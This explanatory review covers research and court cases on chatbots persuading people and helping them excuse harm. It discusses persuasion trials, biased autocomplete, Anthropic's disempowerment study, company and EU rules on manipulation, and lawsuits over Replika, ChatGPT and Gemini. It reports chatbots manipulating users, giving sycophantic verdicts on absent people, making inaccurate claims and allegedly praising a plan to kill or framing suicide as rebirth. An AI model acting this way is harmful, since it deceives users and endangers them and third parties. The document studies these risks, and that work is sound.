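Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. But the human persuaders were ordinary online volunteers who wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. A professional negotiator or fraudster might have done better. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than people overall. It was more persuasive than they were only when arguing for wrong answers, and that comparison used human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

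Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each question after that, mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After participants stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later suggestions less often (60.5% against 72.6%). Participants who did the same with a human persuader did not become more wary.

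In the laptop dilemma, by contrast, an adviser that had recommended potted plants for lazy teammates remained as persuasive as a sensible one. The difference may be because people can check an adviser's quiz answers against what they know. Someone who is sure of a capital city can see when the adviser gets it wrong, and may then doubt its next answer. People can seldom check moral advice this way; the son, for example, can't look up whether taking the money was kind.

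Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more with persuaders who used them. This explains only part of the difference, and counting these words can't show how the persuader used them.

### Facts and moral appeals

In by far the largest of these trials, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 British political issues. They measured, in percentage points, how much more these adults agreed with a statement than people who had no persuasive conversation.

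In each conversation, the model received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. With the simplest, which was only to be as persuasive as it could, the model moved people by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did significantly worse than the simplest instructions. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

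In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between conditions. This is strong evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that adding claims makes a conversation more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the models' instructions, not the number of claims, and instructions to provide evidence may improve an argument in other ways.

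Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to provide evidence, the share of its claims rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly than the reason people were persuaded, because telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive.

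A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift produced by GPT-4o remained. The experiments on moral conversations followed people for two weeks and also found effects that outlasted the chat, though with far fewer participants.

The poor result for moral reframing doesn't show that moral justifications fail, because the subject was politics. Most people know little about topics such as railway funding, so a fact can give them a reason they did not have. A sister who already knows that her brother took the money without asking has less to learn. Moral reframing also means fitting an argument to the listener's values, whereas compassionate framing redescribes an act. But an excuse can still be full of facts. A model could give the brother a page of figures on pension fraud and care-home fees, some of them wrong, all supporting his forecast that the money would be lost anyway. These results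 suggest that such a page might persuade his sister better than three paragraphs about kindness.

### Suggestions while writing

People may also absorb a model's views when it isn't openly arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

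In March 2026, a team led by researchers at Cornell University, including Mor Naaman from the earlier study, published a larger study in *Science Advances*. Co-author Sterling Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that people already encounter autocomplete assistants in e-mail, documents and social media. More than 2,500 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. As they typed, a biased model offered to finish their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the suggestions moved almost half a point towards the model's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

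Warnings did not stop AI autocomplete from shifting people's attitudes. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues added to an approving chatbot failed in much the same way. But in the quiz, people became more wary after noticing a wrong answer themselves. General warnings may do so little because they give people nothing specific to reject, although no single experiment has compared warning people with letting them notice an error themselves.

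*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation of how the suggestions change opinions. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they were judging a biased selection. The study did not test whether this bias causes the change in opinion.

If the explanation is right, it applies to moral judgement more directly than anything else in these trials. Suppose the son starts an e-mail to his sister with "I moved Mum's savings because" and the assistant suggests "she was finding the bank letters stressful". A different assistant might suggest "I needed to clear my debts". Both reasons are true, so he could agree with either without the assistant having to argue for it, and a check for false statements would find nothing.

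### Harm to somebody else

Participants in these trials were never asked to approve of harming another person. Someone who followed bad advice in the DeepMind study would have lost their own bonus or taken a supplement that didn't suit them, and someone who did so in the quiz would have lost their own prize money. The nearest cases are opinions on policies that affect other people, such as the death penalty, but people already disagree about these, and changing one's mind about a law is different from coming to see a cruel act as kind.

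The trials therefore provide more evidence about the third link in the chain, a change in judgement, than about the fourth, and even that evidence concerns a different subject. They show that conversation with a model can change people's beliefs on a large scale without their noticing, but not that the same methods would overcome an objection such as "it wasn't his money". People may resist more strongly when they think an act is wrong, or less strongly when it would benefit them. Advice to lie about a die roll did work, which suggests that temptation helps, but participants in that experiment had no victim to think about.

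Research ethics is the main reason for the gap. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment with people. An experiment that persuaded someone to take a parent's savings would harm the parent, who never agreed to take part. Even a trial that changed only opinions could leave participants more tolerant of cruelty. Researchers usually debrief participants to undo such effects, but telling people afterwards that the writing assistant had been biased did not reverse the shift in their views. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

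Milder tests are possible. In the Hong Kong experiment, a chatbot argued for leniency about misdeeds in one-sentence stories, so nobody was hurt. Researchers could also keep DeepMind's three conditions but let participants take some of another participant's bonus, then secretly repay it. The repaid participants would lose nothing, though the takers would have meant them to, and the model could describe the taking as fair, necessary or kind. This would cover all four links for a very small harm. Researchers would still have to judge whether the results would hold for a large one.

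### A company threshold and a European ban

Google DeepMind relies on tests like the one in its study when deciding how to release its models. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own rules on severe risks. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition for manipulation, which covers models that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". King calls this level exploratory.

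Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), the latest version listed by Google DeepMind in July 2026, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model's test results reach that threshold, experts assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response. They may call for new safeguards or, if they judge the model to be still far from the critical level, a higher alert threshold. The company can still release a model that reaches the critical level once it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In deciding this, it may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with few safeguards.

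An odds ratio doesn't translate easily into such a decision, because there is no obvious point between 1 and 4.76 at which a model becomes dangerous. Assessments under the framework are also, by its own account, partly subjective. The framework covers misuse that could cause harm on a large scale. A chatbot that helped thousands of separate users excuse what they had done to their families might never come near the threshold, because nobody would be misusing it to pursue a goal. Other companies have begun similar tests. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

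Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law passed in 2024, bans certain uses of AI. The bans began to apply in February 2025. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the article prohibits "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. It also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The harm can fall on someone other than the person manipulated, so the mother's loss could count. But the technique must also have seriously impaired the son's ability to make an informed decision and led him to one he would not otherwise have made. That would be hard to show if he had already decided to take the money and the chatbot only worded his reasons better.

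DeepMind's researchers favour a broader test than the law's, which would count manipulative tactics as harmful whether or not they work. They argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and that tactics are easy to measure before release and might predict the effects. Their results weaken the second argument, since the model that used far more tactics changed few more people's minds. The law's test requires significant harm, which an ethical trial must not cause, so evidence that a model has met that test would have to come from its use in the world.

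## Records of real conversations and court cases

The evidence on serious harm involving chatbots comes from AI companies' logs of ordinary conversations and from messages that lawyers and prosecutors submit to courts after something terrible has happened or nearly happened.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude, sampled at random between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these, and the researchers used software to group summaries of similar conversations.

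The ratings concern what Sharma and colleagues call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered, in this sense, to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals somebody's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, and divided it into three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the model's replies could give the user false beliefs about the world.
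- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgements to the model, whose values could then replace their own.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the model.

Anthropic gives an example in which all three could occur. Someone having a difficult time asks whether their partner is manipulative. The model could agree without question (reality), tell them to put protecting themselves before talking things through (value judgement), or draft an angry message that they send unchanged (action).

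The table shows roughly how often each kind occurred.

| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are shares of all conversations, about 40% of which involved software development, where the potential for distortion was very low. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if the same rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. Other chatbots may have quite different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

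The severe column reflects how much users rely on the model, not how much harm somebody might do. A severe rating for value judgements means the user systematically relies on the model to tell right from wrong, and a severe rating for actions means they hand over many decisions in different parts of their life. Suppose the son in the savings example asks once whether moving his mother's money was kind, and the model agrees that it was. Because he has only occasionally sought its opinion, the conversation might well count as mild, whatever happened to the £60,000. A person who consults the model about every text message to a boyfriend could get a higher rating without hurting anyone.

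The framework also measures disempowerment against the user's own values. A man who values revenge and gets help with it is not disempowered under this definition, and the harm to his victim is not counted. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that later work examine how users may disempower other people through AI. Their first filter widens the gap because it was also meant to remove conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. That was reasonable for a study of whether models serve their users well, but it excluded some of the people most interested in an excuse for doing harm. Users who already thought of their plan as a kindness were presumably still included.

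### Checking the classifiers

To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which covered the three kinds of distortion potential and four circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as the user being in distress. The model matched the person exactly on 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level on 96%.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with only four levels, from none to severe, a classifier that always answered "moderate" would be within one level on everything except "none". The sample came from English-language conversations that users had chosen to rate, and it deliberately included many that looked severe. This was sensible, because a random sample of 50 would probably have had no severe cases, but it leaves the rate of false alarms among ordinary conversations uncertain.

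False alarms matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. A rate of 1 in 2,100 amounts to about 714 severe ratings for value judgements, among the 110,233 conversations that passed the filter. If the classifier had wrongly rated one in 154 of these conversations severe, those mistakes alone would account for all 714. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The first filter also missed some cases: in a separate test on 5,000 conversations, it threw out about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

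Sharma and colleagues say the study gives a broad picture, not precise rates. It also used Claude models to judge conversations with Claude. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude. Severe potential probably appears in one conversation in thousands.

### Verdicts on other people

Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, the most common mechanism was judging somebody's character, and the most common targets were people in the user's own life. In romantic disputes, Claude called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users what they deserved. Users repeatedly asked for such verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely disagreed with the answers.

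One group of severe cases involved quarrels with neighbours, relatives, colleagues and institutions. Claude divided the blame by percentage and praised confrontational tactics with words like "devastating". According to the summary, users adopted Claude's descriptions of their opponents "to justify increasingly aggressive actions". This is an everyday example of attribution of blame, which is on Bandura's list.

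In cases of reality distortion, the model was most often wrong or overconfident about what a third party thought or felt, usually because it agreed too readily with the user rather than because it invented facts. A user who suspects a sister of plotting can't check what she is thinking, and neither can the model, which has only the user's account.

But some of these verdicts must have been right. A woman whose partner threatens her may ask whether he is abusive because he has spent years denying it, and a plain "yes" could help her leave. The classifier for value judgements detects whether the user leaves the judgement to Claude, so it can flag a true verdict as readily as a false one. A model also wrote the summaries of each pattern, and Sharma and colleagues found during development that these weren't always faithful to the transcripts. The phrases in the summaries are illustrations, not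 exact quotations. The summaries are good evidence that Claude gives moral verdicts on absent people, but much weaker evidence of how often it is unfair to them.

Anthropic stresses that users were not passively manipulated. They asked for judgements and scripts, and Claude supplied them instead of asking users what they thought. This fits the experiments on sycophancy. This interpretation also suits the company, because it puts much of the responsibility on users. But someone who asks a chatbot or a friend "am I wrong?" may expect an honest answer, and has not necessarily given up their own judgement.

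### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had rated a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The people who rate replies are not typical of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, the result counts against the idea that users notice such distortions and dislike them.

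The pattern changed where users seemed to have acted on what they were told. Conversations with signs that the user had taken actions or made value judgements against their own values were rated below average. Anthropic overstates this result by calling it a reversal, which suggests that people come to see the problem once they live with the consequences. The signs that the classifier looked for often included expressions of regret, so these conversations were bound to get poor ratings. For value judgements, the researchers also found no confirmed examples on which to test the classifier. The result for reality distortion doesn't have this problem and is more disturbing, because users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations above average.

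As with flattery, training on these ratings could reinforce the behaviour. Developers often use them to build a preference model, a second model that scores replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing the replies the model scored highest made little difference to how often these prompts produced such answers.

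Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The increase appeared within the riskiest subjects, so more people discussing their private lives doesn't fully explain it. It might reflect new models, more trusting users or a change in who leaves ratings, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell which.

### Why potential is not harm

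Sharma and colleagues use the example of a doctor to explain what they mean by "potential". Doctors control access to medicines and shape what patients believe about their own health, so every consultation has the potential to disempower the patient. The outcome depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Likewise, a severe rating describes the user's position and does not show what happened next.

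The researchers looked for signs that the potential had been realised. They found that users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), and had taken actions they regretted or that were otherwise misaligned in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Many of these actions involved sending a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some users wrote afterwards that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me".

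The study found no realised cases of distorted value judgements in the December sample. This kind of distortion is the closest to rationalisation, but finding none does not show that people's moral judgement stayed intact, because the method could detect a change only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The more completely an excuse persuades someone, the more likely the method is to miss it. A person who has come to believe that a cruel act was fair has nothing to regret and no reason to write that their values have changed.

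Even a user who reports having acted might have done the same without Claude. The study also did not track users across conversations, so it would have missed anyone who did what they had planned after a conversation ended and never mentioned it again.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

Court cases start with an act that someone is known to have committed or attempted. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was armed and told an officer that he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created in the Replika app.

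Prosecutors presented some of these messages in court. When Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, the chatbot answered that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this very wise. Chail already had a moral justification, revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of Indian civilians. The chatbot mostly responded with praise, approving of his reason and making him sound admirable for holding it. He also believed that he and Sarai would be together after his death.

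Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, among other charges, so the court did not have to decide whether he had committed it. In October 2023, Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five years on extended licence. He was to stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough to go to prison. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had homicidal thoughts and acted on them before then. Chail had also tried to get jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family.

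The Chail case is the most firmly established of the three because the criminal case is finished. The messages are genuine, and no one disputes that the chatbot encouraged him. But Replika's maker, Luka, was not on trial. The court was deciding how much Chail was to blame and how much treatment he should receive. It did not have to decide whether Luka was at fault or whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the app.

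### The estate of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, in the Connecticut home they shared, and then killed himself. That December, the executor of her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its partner Microsoft in a California state court.

The estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed and added to Soelberg's delusions over many months. The estate says the chatbot agreed that people were spying on him, treated a blinking printer in the house as a sign of surveillance, supported his belief that his mother had tried to poison him, and assured him that he wasn't mad. The model was GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn an overly sycophantic update to it that spring.

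On this account, the chatbot presented the victim as an attacker. Someone who believes that his mother is poisoning him can see violence against her as self-defence, and Sykes and Matza's denial of the victim would be a natural next step. But in the exchanges that were public when the estate sued, many of them from videos Soelberg had posted, he and the chatbot didn't discuss killing her. The estate said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full chat history. These exchanges therefore support the claim that ChatGPT reinforced false beliefs about Adams, but not the claim that it justified killing her.

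OpenAI first responded by calling the deaths heartbreaking and promising to review the filings. The company described its continuing work on recognising distress and guiding people towards support, but did not address the substance of the claims. No court has tried the claims yet, so they remain the estate's version of events. Adams took no part in these conversations, so she could not have seen any warning the chatbot showed its user.

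### Gavalas against Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in federal court in California on 4 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the father says that his son first used Google's chatbot, Gemini, for ordinary tasks such as writing help, and that two months of conversation led him into a dangerous spiral.

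According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the chatbot allegedly took a name, claimed to be conscious and called itself Gavalas's wife after he moved to a more advanced version in August. At the end of September it allegedly sent him on armed "missions" near Miami's airport that were meant to cause mass casualties, though nobody was hurt. Mealey's *Father Claims Gemini Encouraged Son's Delusion, Suicide* (2026) reports the father's allegation that the chatbot then told his son suicide would be not a death but a rebirth into a world where he and the chatbot could be together.

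If the messages are as alleged, this is compassionate framing of the most extreme kind. The chatbot uses the language of release and reunion, and the Miami Herald quotes a passage from the complaint in which the chatbot tells him that he has "no more to fight". Calling the earlier plan a "mission" similarly makes an attack on strangers sound like a duty.

Yet the alleged messages did more than redescribe the act. The kind description of the son's transfer contained nothing false, but a promise of rebirth with an AI companion is false. A man who believed it might have thought that he wouldn't die, rather than that his death was acceptable. In both this case and the Adams case, where the false claim was about poisoning, the chatbot is accused mainly of confirming falsehoods, which Sharma and colleagues call distortion of reality. Any change in moral judgement would have followed from that.

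In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that it "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Google also says that AI models are not perfect. Its version and the father's could both be true, since over weeks of conversation a chatbot might give a hotline number one day and return to the story the next. The father also alleges that Gavalas's account set off 38 internal flags for sensitive content and that nobody at Google stepped in.

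The legal argument so far has been about whether the case can proceed. In May 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss it. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports the company's argument that although the father complains of faulty design, his claims are really about what the chatbot wrote, and that product liability was developed for physical things, not ideas. In a July brief, described in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argued that the constitutional protection of free speech also covers the use of tools like Gemini. That brief is the latest reported step, and the judge appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

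In May 2025, another federal judge, Anne Conway in Florida, refused to dismiss a suit despite a similar free-speech defence (Claims Journal, 2025). Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with one of its chatbots and killed himself. Google was a defendant there too. Judge Conway decided only that the companies had not yet shown that the Constitution barred the claim, and her ruling does not bind the court in California.

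The ruling on Google's motion to dismiss the Gavalas case won't establish what happened. In deciding such a motion, an American judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. The chatbot may have written what the complaint alleges even if the judge dismisses the case. If the case goes ahead, the father will have the chance to prove that it did, and that its messages caused his son's death.

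### Illness, excerpts and missing comparisons

All three cases are hard to interpret because the person was, or may have been, seriously ill. The judge found that Chail's murderous thoughts came before his psychosis, and news reports described years of trouble in Soelberg's life before ChatGPT. Someone who is becoming delusional may turn to a chatbot because of the illness, talk to it for hours and steer it towards the delusion. The transcript would then look just like one from a person whom the chatbot had made ill.

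The chatbots may still have done harm, because an illness that began earlier can get worse, and encouragement may matter most to somebody who is already losing touch with other people. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who were more vulnerable had more conversations with potential for distortion, and more signs that distortion had occurred. But this is a correlation, and we can't tell from it, or from the cases, how much the model contributed to the distortion and how much came from the users themselves.

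The public also sees only a small part of these conversations. Lawyers write a complaint to make the strongest case for their client, so they will quote the most shocking lines from thousands of messages. A company has equally good reason to count the times its chatbot referred the user to a hotline. Neither side is lying by being selective. But a reader who has seen only the excerpts can't tell how often, if ever, the chatbot resisted the delusion, which may be the most important fact in the Gavalas case.

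The court cases also leave out people who had similar conversations and did nothing. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users by late 2025. If one adult in 100,000 developed a violent delusion each year for reasons unrelated to AI, about 8,000 of them would be ChatGPT users, and many would have discussed their delusion with it. A few dozen lawsuits could therefore have arisen even if chatbots caused no violence. Chatbots could also have caused a good deal of it, since most families never see the messages and most harm doesn't lead to a lawsuit. Telling these possibilities apart would require a comparison with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

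### What only the records contain

Still, the records contain information that experiments can't supply, such as the order of events. Chail's messages date from before he acted, unlike the testimony of the Meseritz-Obrawalde nurses. They show that he received approval for his plan while he could still have dropped it, which is the order that Sykes and Matza's theory requires, but they don't show that the approval influenced him.

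The cases also involve kinds of people and lengths of use that no experiment has covered. The live chats in Cheng and colleagues' study lasted eight exchanges and concerned mild quarrels. Chail wrote thousands of messages in under a month, and Gavalas, by his father's account, spent two months with a chatbot he came to regard as his wife. Researchers normally, and rightly, exclude people in crisis from persuasion trials. Yet about one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, so such people regularly use chatbots, and results from healthy volunteers may not apply to them.

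A single well-documented case can also refute a claim that something never happens. Chail's messages prove that a commercial chatbot praised a man's plan to kill when he meant to carry it out. Replika in 2021 was a far cruder system than Gemini or GPT-4o, so his case is little evidence of how often current models would do the same. If the father's excerpts are genuine and fairly chosen, they would show that a much more advanced model, with safeguards and a hotline message that worked, could do something comparable over a long conversation. Tests that send a model one or two messages would probably not detect this.

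The companies already have much of the missing evidence on their servers. Sharma and colleagues recommend following users across several conversations and interviewing them, which would help to show whether a moral verdict had any effect on the user. If a lawsuit gets past the motion to dismiss, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other. A complete chat history would show at least how often the chatbot objected and whether it or the user first described the death as a rebirth.
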